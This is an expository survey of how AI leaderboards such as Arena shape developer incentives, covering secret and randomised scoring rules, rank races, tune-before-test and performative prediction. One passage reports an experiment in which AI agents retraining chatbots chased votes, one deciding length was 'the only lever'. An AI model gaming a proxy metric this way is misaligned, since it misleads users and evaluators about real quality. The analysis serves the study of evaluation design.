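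Secrecy can make the bank's decisions much less accurate even if applicants' guess about the rule is nearly right. For example, the bank might require a credit score of 700 while applicants believe it requires 690. Few people start with a score between the two, so the guess would be correct for almost everyone. But everyone who improves their score to qualify stops at 690, and the bank rejects them all. Ghalme and colleagues prove that whenever secrecy changes a person's result, the bank rejects someone it would have accepted under a published rule. Secrecy can make the decisions more accurate if enough of these people didn't deserve a loan, but the paper gives a condition under which it must make them less accurate. In experiments on a large set of loan requests, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from.

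A leaderboard has no pass mark, so the result doesn't carry over exactly, but developers with little information would probably still be at a disadvantage. They might spend months on a feature that the operator had stopped rewarding.

### Drawing the rule at random

An operator can instead publish the possible rules and pick one at random after developers have finished their work. The idea dates back to at least 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that random rules can improve both accuracy and efficiency when the scorer sees a single feature.

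*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses an incentive scheme that sets the weights on two tasks by lottery. The agent knows which task is easier, but the employer doesn't, and the employer wants a balance of both. With any published linear contract, or even a choice of several, at least one type of agent will neglect a task. So the employer commits to tossing a coin between two contracts, each paying more for a different task. An agent who dislikes risk then works on both tasks to insure against either outcome.

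With the lottery, the employer must compensate the agent for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract is better if the agent has no private knowledge about the tasks, if the agent isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer cares little about balance. The lottery is better if, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or if the agent is very averse to risk and the employer can measure performance precisely.

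One of their motivating cases is the U.S. News ranking of American law schools. U.S. News used to publish the exact weights behind it. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

AI developers may not be cautious enough for a lottery to work. In the example with two developers, suppose the operator tosses a coin to set $b$ at 0.5 or 0. A developer that cares only about its average score will act as if $b$ were 0.25, so A and B add 10 and 30 units of style. A then wins by 5 points if $b$ is 0.5 and by 15 if it is 0. Publishing a weight of 0.25 would have led to the same behaviour and a certain lead of 10 points. A developer that gains mostly from being first might even like the lottery, and specialise in the hope that the result favours it.

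### Drawing the tasks at random

Randomness can also broaden what developers work on. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper from Stanford and Harvard for NeurIPS 2026. In their setup, an evaluator wants AI models to do well on all the tasks that matter to society but knows only some of those tasks. Developers may know others, for instance from their private safety tests.

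If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, developers have no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that whenever the evaluator's set is incomplete, any fixed choice of tasks will in some cases lead the developer to build a model that is not the best one for society. It proposes drawing one task at random from the evaluator's set after the developer has finished its model. The developer therefore prepares for every task it thinks might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

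What the developer believes is therefore crucial. Let $\mu$ be the true importance of each task and $\tilde\pi$ the developer's belief about how likely each one is to appear. The loss to society is at most

$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any task's score, and TV is a distance between the two distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A developer whose beliefs match society's needs will build the best possible model. But the loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the bound tells us nothing once the distance reaches a quarter.

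The obvious cost is noise. If task scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $k$ randomly drawn tasks has a variance of about $\sigma^2/k$. Drawing more tasks makes the score steadier, but on a leaderboard that runs every week it also shows developers more of what the evaluator tests. In a version where the developer starts with correct beliefs and learns from each round, the bound on the loss after $t$ rounds is

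$$4B\cdot\frac{kt}{kt+|F|}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and four drawn each week, the guarantee runs out after 33 weeks. With 32 drawn each week, it runs out after four.

An evaluator can counteract this by looking for gaps in its tests, for example through users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, reducing the tasks to eight underlying skills. The evaluator began with 90 tasks that covered only four of the skills. When it made these corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. Otherwise the loss grew over the rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks. The developers were simulated,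 so we don't know whether real ones would respond as the theory predicts.

The paper also gives a formula for how many tasks to draw, which weighs noise and loss equally:

$$k^*=\frac{\sigma\rho|F|}{\sqrt{\rho|F|}-\sigma}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of its test distribution that the evaluator corrects each round. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the formula recommends about two tasks per round. The resulting score would have a standard deviation of 21 points. Giving every model the same two tasks would cancel some of this noise in comparisons, but probably far too little to separate models as close as Arena's leaders. An operator that wants precise rankings would have to draw many more tasks and accept faster leakage.

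Arena already has much of the benefit of random tasks, because its users choose the questions and developers can't know them in advance. This encourages developers to prepare for a wide range of topics, though only those that Arena's users ask about. But it does little to stop developers from improving how answers look rather than how good they are. If voters like long, confident answers on nearly every topic, a developer can prepare a winning style without knowing the questions. Truong and colleagues assume that a higher score on a task always means better performance on it, but this may not hold when voters can't spot errors.

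Unpredictable checks would be more useful against this problem. An operator could have experts verify a small random sample of the answers and lower a model's score for false claims. Developers wouldn't know which answers the experts would check, so they would have to make all of them more accurate. The penalty would have to be large to make up for the small sample, so a model's score would depend more on which answers happened to be checked.

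Hidden tests also require readers to trust the operator. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability, and this matters especially for Arena, which earns money from the companies it ranks. An operator could publish the tasks after each round so that outsiders could check the scores, but developers would also learn from the published tasks.

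## Competition between developers for rank

In the earlier example with two developers, each point of score had a fixed value, so neither had to consider the other. In practice, developers benefit mostly from their rank, and one can move up only if another moves down. How much work is worth doing therefore depends on what rivals do, and a developer may have to keep working just to hold its rank.

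In game theory, the followers in a *Stackelberg game*, such as the one between Jury and Contestant, see the leader's choice before making their own. Here the operator leads and the developers follow. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The competition can settle down if developers reach an equilibrium, but if none exists, at least one developer always has a reason to change its choice.

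### Why the race may never settle

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen and colleagues model a benchmark as a game of this kind. Each model has a latent quality $\theta$, which the developers know but the operator can't observe. A developer can also put in effort $e$ that helps only on the benchmark, such as training on questions in the same format. The model's score $v(\theta,e)$ depends on both. The model in place $j$ earns a reward $R_j$, so its developer's payoff is

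$$R_j-c(e)$$

where $c(e)$ is the cost of the effort. The paper assumes that a better model scores higher for the same effort, and that extra effort adds less and less until the score levels off. It also assumes that a weaker model's disadvantage, measured in the extra effort it needs to reach a given score, never shrinks as the target score rises.

Under these assumptions, any equilibrium ranks the models correctly and involves no benchmark-specific effort. The developer in last place gains nothing from such effort, so it stops. The developer above it can then keep its rank without effort, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to first place.

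However, this equilibrium exists only if nobody is tempted to overtake. Let $e_r$ be the least effort with which the model in place $r$ could pass the one above it when nobody else makes an effort. The condition, for every place below the first, is

$$c(e_r)\ge R_{r-1}-R_r$$

If overtaking costs less than it brings for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium.

Suppose developer A's model would score 1,500 without special effort and B's would score 1,490. First place is worth 30 more than second, each extra point costs 1, and A wins ties. The developers take turns, each choosing its best reply to the other's latest score:

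| Step | A's score | B's score | First place | Reason for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500 | 1,490 | A | – |
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,501 | B | B pays 11 to gain 30 |
| 2 | 1,501 | 1,501 | A | A pays 1 to regain 30 |
| 3 | 1,501 | 1,502 | B | B now pays 12 |
| 38 | 1,519 | 1,519 | A | A now pays 19 |
| 39 | 1,519 | 1,490 | A | Passing A would cost B the whole 30, so it gives up |
| 40 | 1,500 | 1,490 | A | A no longer needs its extra points |

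After 40 steps the developers are back where they started, and B has the same reason to overtake as before. If first place were worth only 10 more than second, B would never have tried to overtake.

The theorem assumes that each developer chooses a definite level of effort. If developers instead choose at random, so that rivals can't predict their effort, the example does have an equilibrium. Each developer makes no effort a third of the time and otherwise aims for a score between 1,500 and 1,520, with every score in that range equally likely. B's model, the worse of the two, comes first 44% of the time. Together the developers spend an average of 20 competing for a prize of 30.

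Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is endless tuning rather than a stable but wrong ranking. But readers see a leaderboard as it stands on a particular day, and in the example the wrong model is often ahead.

Developers are under the most pressure to overtake a rival where moving up one place increases the reward most. If only the winner gets attention, the pressure is strongest at the top, and if readers look only at the first ten models, it is strongest around tenth place. Developers would have less reason to overtake each other if rewards declined gradually with rank, but the leaderboard's operator doesn't control the rewards. Overtaking also takes little effort when scores are close, as they are near the top of Arena.

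The model leaves out sampling error, which can weaken the incentive. If each score in the example has a standard error of 10 points, as it would after about 1,200 votes, an extra point raises a developer's chance of coming first by at most 2.8 percentage points. That is worth 0.85 but costs 1, so neither developer makes any effort, and A comes first 76% of the time, compared with 56% when scores are exact and developers randomise. With four times as many votes, an extra point can be worth up to 1.7, so the incentive returns. More precise scores can therefore make a ranking less accurate once developers respond to the ranking. This result depends on the numbers chosen, and having few votes also makes clones and private testing more rewarding.

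### Giving every model the same preparation

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose tune-before-test, a protocol in which the operator gives every model the same training for the task before scoring it. Any extra training a developer does for the task then raises its model's score less than it would have without the shared training.

With $\Delta$ units of common training and extra effort $e$ from its developer, a model's score becomes $v(\theta,\Delta+e)$. Chen and colleagues prove that the effort needed to overtake another model never falls as $\Delta$ increases. Once $\Delta$ is large enough that no developer would gain on balance by overtaking the model ranked just above its own, there is an equilibrium in which no developer makes extra effort and the models are ranked by latent quality. The operator should choose the smallest $\Delta$ that achieves this, because the operator pays for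 the common training.

How much is enough depends on how quickly the models learn. The paper fits learning curves in which the log-odds of a model's score, rescaled to run from its lowest to its highest possible level, equal $\alpha+\beta\log(1+e)$. If two models have the same lowest and highest levels, the weaker one needs this much extra effort to catch up:

$$e(\Delta)=(1+e_0)(1+\Delta)^{1/\gamma}-(1+\Delta)$$

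Here $e_0$ is the effort needed without common training, and $\gamma$ is the weaker model's $\beta$ divided by the stronger one's. Chen and colleagues estimate $e_0$ at 13.7 training steps and $\gamma$ at 0.33 for the pair hardest to stabilise. If moving up a place were worth 1,000 steps of effort, deterring the weaker model's developer would take about four common steps, compared with 72 if the two models learned equally fast ($\gamma=1$).

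Their main case study uses Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and Winogrande, a test of whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The researchers treated size as a stand-in for latent quality. They trained each model on the benchmark's own training questions, eight per step, and used the fitted curves to calculate how much extra training would change the ranking. Before any common training, 18 extra steps for one model were enough to change it. After all the models had trained for 500 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would need another 5,890 to match the 14-billion-parameter one. After 3,000 common steps, changing any rank would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

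The last figure is 128 times the length of the common training and comes from extending the curves, so it indicates only that the number is very large. The models also differed in size much more than neighbours on a leaderboard usually differ in quality. On HellaSwag, another of the study's nine benchmarks, smaller models could not catch up with larger ones however long they trained, so there was no incentive to remove. Chen and colleagues expect real competitors to be closer. If so, the operator would probably need more common training than these experiments suggest.

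### Whether this could work with votes

Chen and colleagues tested tune-before-test only on benchmarks with fixed questions and known answers, so predictions about how it would work on Arena rest on analysis rather than evidence.

Arena would first have to choose training data. The closest thing it has to Winogrande's training questions is its archive of battles, and training every model on that archive would teach them all to write the kind of answer that wins votes. A developer could then no longer lead just by discovering before its rivals that voters like long answers. But the training would probably also make every model wordier and less willing to say "I don't know". The ranking would show which models win the most votes after the same training. If more capable models are also better at sounding right when they are wrong, the ranking would reward both abilities.

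Arena could instead train every model on answers that experts had checked. This would avoid teaching bad habits, but it would do little to discourage developers from training for votes, which would still bring large gains.

The assumption that scores level off is also less reliable for votes than for tests. A test has a maximum score, but a more appealing answer can always beat the current favourite. Even if changes to length and layout stopped winning votes, a developer could look for a new way to please voters that the common training didn't cover.

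Arena doesn't have the weights of closed models, so each developer would have to do the training itself or let Arena do it through a service. Arena would struggle to check that a developer had done only the agreed training. The leaderboard would also rank models that nobody could use, as it did with Llama 4, and Arena's current rules are meant to prevent that.

A milder version would give all developers the same battles at the same time. This would remove the advantage of receiving more data, but developers would still choose how much to train on it. Style control serves part of the same aim without any training.

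### Whether competition makes models alike

If every developer pursues the same votes, users may end up choosing between near-identical models. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows how rewarding a model's win rate could cause this. In the paper's setup, a developer divides a fixed amount of quality between tasks. Users see answers from several models and usually choose the best one.

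In one of their examples, the existing model is worth 5 to users on each of two tasks, and a new model has 12 units of quality to divide. The last column works out what users would get in total from both tasks:

| New model's quality on the two tasks | Average win rate | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| No new model | – | 10.0 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 |

Users would do far better with the specialist, because they could use it for one task and the old model for the other, but the developer wins more often with the all-rounder. Once a model beats its rival nearly every time on a task, improving it further there wins almost no more battles, so the developer gains more by working on the other task. The incentive can reverse for a weak entrant. With only 8 units to divide, an even split wins 27% of the time, while specialising wins 48%.

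Donahue and Raghavan prove that a strong enough entrant will always even out its win rates across tasks. They propose a *weighted win rate*, which multiplies a model's chance of winning by the value of its answer. An operator could estimate that value by asking voters to rate the answer they chose on a scale such as 1 to 10. Under this measure, the specialist in the example would score 12.0 in total and the all-rounder 8.8. The weighted version leaves users better off whenever the ordinary win rate would lead a new model's developer to even out the model's win rates.

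This remedy relies on users choosing a different model for each task. Someone who uses one model for everything gets 12 units from either design. Ratings would also reflect voters' mistakes, since the tenant who prefers a confidently wrong answer will probably rate it highly too.

In practice, developers can't move quality freely between tasks, and some are better than others at certain kinds of work. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) accounts for this by giving each developer its own "production function", which describes how investment turns into capability. In the model, developers invest in several capabilities to raise their average win rate. Because a win rate changes gradually, unlike a rank, an equilibrium can exist if returns to investment diminish fast enough.

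If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If that equilibrium is stable, small differences between developers lead to small differences between their models. Developers specialise only if their comparative advantage is large enough. In one example with two developers and two capabilities, each developer is four times as productive as the other in a different capability, and in equilibrium each invests only in its stronger one. But developers with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, a leaderboard gives 65% of the weight to one capability, and two developers with very different production functions reach almost the same balance of capabilities by investing in different things.

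Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's scores for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They took each developer's best model and adjusted its scores for its overall strength and each category's average, to find where each developer was unusually strong or weak.

Some of these differences lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter. Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic in following instructions and handling longer questions. On average, two developers' profiles were no more alike than randomly shuffled profiles, which the researchers interpreted as little evidence of a common profile.

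That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because subtracting each category's average also removes whatever the developers have in common. Even if every developer had moved in the same direction, the small differences left over could look unrelated. The size of the differences is more informative: it grew at first and then shrank, which suggests that the models have lately become somewhat more alike, though not interchangeable.

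Developers also tended to catch up where they were behind. Across 106 changes in 12 developers' leading models, each additional 10 points of gap to the best rival was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Some of this could be chance, because an unluckily low score makes a model look further behind and its successor look more improved. A comparison of scores from random halves of 116,257 battles suggests that luck alone produced about 1 point of apparent catching up for each 10-point gap, though these battles covered only four months and a few of the categories.

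Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its margin over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, so the crowding doesn't come only from companies entering more models. In Chen and colleagues' model, such crowding makes overtaking easier and a settled outcome less likely.

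Raman and colleagues also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the text OpenRouter processed. From January 2025 to August 2026, the effective number of developers in use, a measure that gives more weight to those with larger shares, grew by a factor of 2.7. Customers may be choosing different models for their different strengths, or they may equally find the models so similar that they choose by price, which would also spread usage.

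These data don't show that Arena caused the changes. Developers learn from one another's research and serve many of the same customers, so their models might have converged without a leaderboard.

### How larger prizes affect shortcuts

Chen and colleagues' model has only one kind of effort, and it is useless outside the benchmark, so a larger prize can only make matters worse. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by adding a useful kind. Their contestants divide their time between *creative* effort, such as devising a new method, and *mechanistic* effort, such as trying many standard settings to see which scores best. Expected performance is

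$$\mu=\nu(a,\theta)+\xi(b)$$

where $a$ is creative effort, $b$ is mechanistic effort and $\theta$ is ability. More able people get more from creative effort, while mechanistic effort works equally well for everyone. Contestants earn a prize for their rank and also benefit from good performance itself, for instance through their reputation.

The paper compares how people work in a contest with how they would work alone. It defines performance manipulation as increasing mechanistic effort because of the contest without increasing creative effort. Only the least able contestants do this. Others increase their creative effort too, because mechanistic effort brings diminishing returns and they need another way to stay competitive.

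Qiu and colleagues prove that widening the reward gaps between ranks reduces the share of contestants who manipulate in this sense, but not the total amount of mechanistic work. The least able contestants still do only mechanistic work, and may do more of it.

Which model describes Arena better depends on whether developers run out of easy ways to win votes. If adding headings and length soon stops helping, a larger prize could push developers towards better answers. If developers can keep finding new habits that voters like, a larger prize will mostly produce more of those habits. The number of easy gains can also grow. In Qiu and colleagues' model, AI makes mechanistic work more productive, and once it is productive enough, nobody makes any creative effort and the results no longer show who is able.

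The researchers used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in 1,355 programs that people entered in 28 contests between 2010 and 2021 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The programs used about one creative technique on average, but participants whom Kaggle classed as experts used 0.41 more than others in the same contest. The number of mechanistic techniques, about 13, did not differ measurably between the two groups. Each additional creative technique was associated with a score 0.86 points higher on the contests' 100-point accuracy measure, compared with 0.05 points for each additional mechanistic technique.

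These results fit the assumption that ability matters more for creative work, but the measures are rough. Of the techniques that the original language model labelled creative, only 63% got the same label from a stronger model, and the researchers used the stronger model's label where the two differed. Only about 3% of entries had public code. Kaggle also awards expert status according to how popular a person's shared code is, so inventive programs may have helped their authors become "experts". The study didn't observe the same people working without a contest or compare how they worked under steeper and flatter prizes, so its central claims about competition still rest on the theory.

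## How a leaderboard changes what it measures

Arena recalculates its scores and style coefficients as new votes come in. Those votes compare answers that developers shaped with the previous rules and results in mind, and developers then respond to the new results. Performative prediction is the study of such loops, in which a published score or forecast changes the data that people later use to judge it.

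### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty, drivers will fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this problem made economic forecasting impossible (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). But in work published in 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after publication.

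Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to statistical models. Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a prediction rule, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using it, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the loss, or how badly the rule predicts a case $z$. The *performative risk* is the rule's average loss on the data it brings about:

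$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A rule is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is *performatively stable* if no other rule would predict the data it brings about any better:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Trying other rules on the current data is enough to check that a rule is stable. Checking that it is optimal also requires knowing how the data would change under every other rule.

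People often deal with changing data by refitting, which means finding the rule that best fits the latest data, using it, and repeating this when new data arrive. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the published forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps refitting will publish 70%, 74%, 74.8% and eventually settle at 75%. That forecast is stable because publishing it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%, so refitting no longer changes it.

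A forecast of 75% isn't optimal, however. With squared error as the loss, its average loss is 0.1875, while a forecast of 83.3% has an average loss of 0.1833. The higher forecast is an exaggeration, since the coin would then land heads only 76.7% of the time, but it also makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are.

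Refitting can also cycle forever. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who publishes 0 will observe a 1 and publish 1 next time, then observe a 0 and go back to publishing 0.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable rule if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit change in the settings, $\gamma$ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If the condition fails, refitting may never settle. The paper also proves that a stable rule and an optimal one can differ by at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is how fast the loss can change with the data, so the difference is small when the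 data shift only a little in response to the settings.

When they respond strongly, a stable rule can be much worse than the best one. Suppose the school from the earlier example, which wants only families with more than 100 books, gets one applicant family each year for every possible number of books. The school first admits anyone with at least 101. Families with as few as 62 buy enough to get in, so the next year the school raises the bar to 102, which would have excluded everyone who stopped at 101. New families buy enough to meet the new bar, and the school keeps raising it until it reaches 120. At that point, 20 undeserving and 20 deserving families stop exactly at the bar, so raising it again would not reduce the number of mistakes. The school stays at 120 and wrongly admits 20 families a year, although a bar of 140 would produce no mistakes. It can find that bar only by anticipating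 how families will respond.

### What the terms mean on a leaderboard

| In the theory | On a leaderboard |
|---|---|
| The rule in use | The model scores and style coefficients |
| The data that shift | Developers' answers, and perhaps users' questions and tastes |
| The loss | How badly the scores and coefficients predict votes |
| Refitting | Estimating the scores and coefficients again from new votes |

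Because Arena estimates the scores and style coefficients together, both can change when developers change their models' answers. To see how this might affect style control, suppose that developers can lengthen answers in many ways, each adding one standard deviation of length. Suppose also that the values voters place on these additions are spread evenly from 0 to 86 points, so the average is the 43 points that LMSYS found.

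At first developers make all the additions, and the operator estimates their value at 43 points and deducts that amount. Developers then keep only the additions worth more than 43 points, which average 64.5, so the operator's next estimate is 64.5. The one after that is about 75. With repeated estimates, the deduction converges to 86 points, at which no addition is worth making. After the third estimate, developers would drop a clear explanation of a legal deadline that is worth 70 points to voters because it helps them.

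Real coefficients should rise less than this, because answer length also varies for reasons unrelated to the scoring rule, such as what the user asked. But the example shows that regularly updating an adjustment doesn't ensure that it removes only the useless part of a style.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The convergence theorem assumes that a small change to the rule causes only a small change in the data. That may be reasonable for a bank with thousands of applicants, whose individual decisions average out. But models from four companies account for over 60% of the appearances in the Arena battles that Singh and colleagues examined, so one company can shift the data abruptly by retraining its models.

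Rewards for rank make abrupt changes more likely. A developer 30 points behind its nearest rival may ignore a small change to the rule, but one two points behind may start a new training run. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond instead of modelling what they want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when researchers model participants as perfectly rational, responses jump sharply, and stable rules can cease to exist if some participants don't act strategically. Competition between developers could keep the answers changing even under a fixed rule.

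The basic theory also assumes that the same scoring rule always produces the same data. But developers remember what they have learned about voters, so returning to an old rule would not bring back the old answers. New models also improve for reasons unrelated to the leaderboard.

The most important difference is that a forecaster wants to predict outcomes, whereas a leaderboard's readers want to know which model is best. The loss in Arena's calculation measures only how well the scores predict votes.

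### Predicting votes is not enough

A leaderboard can therefore predict votes very well while the votes become a worse guide to quality. Suppose the quality of model A's answers stays 20 points above model B's, but each year B's developer gains another 20 points by making B's tone warmer. In the first year, before B's tone has changed, A should win 52.9% of their battles. In the second year it should win 50%, and in the third 47.1%. If the operator refits the scores every year, they will keep predicting new votes accurately, even though by the third year they rank B above A, whose answers are still better.

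The definition of a stable rule allows this because it doesn't include latent quality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, since the data a rule brings about give no reason to doubt it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes methods for finding predictors that shape the data and still make predictions computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It also raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable.

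Fresh votes, which Arena relies on to remove lucky scores, therefore can't show that voters are choosing the more helpful or honest answer.

### Looking for drift with outside tests

The most direct check would be to compare Arena scores with independent tests every year, but nobody seems to have published such a series. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, so even tests with known answers rank models somewhat differently. Epoch AI also warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models span several years, because newer models are better at almost everything. Arena scores could thus correlate well with test results across all models since 2023 even if they were a poor guide to which of this year's models is more accurate, so a yearly check should compare only models of similar age.

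*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares 13 models' skill scores with their Arena scores at a single point in time. The average of eight underlying skills correlated with Arena scores, but skills that require careful checking, such as factual precision and deep reasoning, correlated only weakly. The paper attributes this partly to voters' preference for fluent, confident answers and partly to the limited range of questions on Arena. Repeating the comparison would show whether the weak correlations are getting weaker.

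Huang and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after measurement. Their ten AI agents retrained their chatbots after seeing people's votes, and the correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled human ratings fell from 0.72 before the retraining to 0.30 afterwards. Some agents had clearly learned what voters liked. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. Another chose between versions of its chatbot using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

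The fall from 0.72 to 0.30 is what drift would look like, but with only ten chatbots it could easily be chance. Part of the fall also reflects how the benchmarks work. One chatbot lost much of its benchmark progress because it stopped ending its answers in a format the scoring software could read. WildBench, on which an AI judge rates chat answers, still had a correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings without style control, down from 0.95. The agents' extra training time may also have contributed.

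Other evidence suggests that votes still largely follow capability. In a draft paper estimating demand for models on Arena, the economist Caoui attributes 61% of an average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence, and 71% for coding. The remaining 39% could include both useful features and charm, so the estimate doesn't rule out drift in what the leaderboard measures.

### Style coefficients over time

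Style coefficients are easier to track because Arena already estimates them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes them as fairly stable over time. Arena's published length coefficients were also similar in August 2024 (0.249) and April 2025 (0.238). These figures show no sign of the steady rise in the invented example above.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39 between the two rounds of voting, while the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. A difference as large as the one for length would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The rounds also had different questions and answers, so the voters' tastes may not have changed.

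Even stable coefficients would not rule out drift, because they measure how much voters reward a given difference in style, not how much developers exploit that preference. If voters liked flattery as much as before but one company's models had become twice as flattering, the coefficient would stay the same while the ranking changed.

### Changing voters and questions

To find out whether voters change over time, an operator has to compare their votes on models that stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

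The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, a rough way to follow individual voters. People who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. The rise persisted when the researchers accounted for the language, difficulty and content of the questions. They think voters came to expect more as AI improved, though they could not separate this from other gradual changes, such as voters reading more closely.

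Voters' choices between the two answers changed much less. Over seven months in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, though the estimated change is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Voters' relative preferences were therefore fairly steady, which is reassuring for a ranking. But the test used old models whose developers could no longer adapt them, so it doesn't show whether newer models won for good reasons.

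Higher standards can still affect the gaps between scores. Huang and colleagues, following Arena's method, count "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Suppose one model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If 70% of all votes pick a winner, that model leads by 83 points. If that share falls to 56%, a drop similar to the one Chen and colleagues estimate for the first seven months of 2024, its lead shrinks to 66 points. Two models' scores can therefore move closer together when neither model has changed and voters who pick a winner choose the same one as often as before.

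Nearly all the fixed models showed the same rise, so Chen and colleagues could remove most of it. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model and subtracted that change, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An operator could do the same by keeping a few old models in its battles. Saved answers to fixed questions would be a stricter reference, because old models still receive new questions.

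A model's rank depends on those questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that Arena's rankings varied substantially between categories, with sharp differences in mathematics and data processing. LMArena reported that the share of prompts about code and the share it classed as hard had both risen by mid-2025. The share classed as instruction following fell, but mainly because LMArena had switched to a stricter classifier, so the drop mostly doesn't reflect a change in what users asked.

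The site's design also affects the data. After a redesign in May 2025, users could continue a conversation after voting, and the site passed the winning answer to two new models. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though Arena had not changed its scoring formula.

### More than one leaderboard

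Developers also respond to other leaderboards and to their own customers. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) extends the theory to several decision-makers whose choices affect one another's data, such as navigation apps that send drivers onto the same roads. If a rival leaderboard rewarded short answers, developers might shorten their answers everywhere, which would change Arena's data even if Arena kept the same rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that refitting by several players at once can still converge under conditions that, again, include fairly smooth responses.

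How much any one operator matters depends on its *performative power*, which *Performative Power* (2022) introduces as a measure of how far a firm can steer the people who use its platform. It is the largest average change in their behaviour that the firm could cause:

$$P=\max_{a}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[d_i(a)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants, $a$ is any action open to the firm, and $d_i(a)$ is how much participant $i$'s behaviour would change if the firm took that action. Suppose an operator could deduct points for length, and this would lead one of five developers to shorten its average answer by 100 tokens, another to shorten its average answer by 50, and the other three to change nothing. The average change would be 30 tokens, and if no other action would have a larger average effect, that is the operator's performative power over length.

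Meta tuned the Llama 4 model it submitted to Arena to do well there but, according to Zuckerberg, did not do the same for the model it released. Arena may therefore have strongly influenced the submitted model but had very little effect on the one people could download. Arena now requires the two to be identical, so the same incentives also affect the released model.

Nobody seems to have measured Arena's performative power, but a change Arena made in August 2025 may make this possible. It stopped using style control for its search leaderboard but kept it for ordinary text. If models' search answers then grew longer relative to their text answers, this would suggest that developers were responding to the change. Researchers would have to rule out other causes, such as new search tools that return more material.

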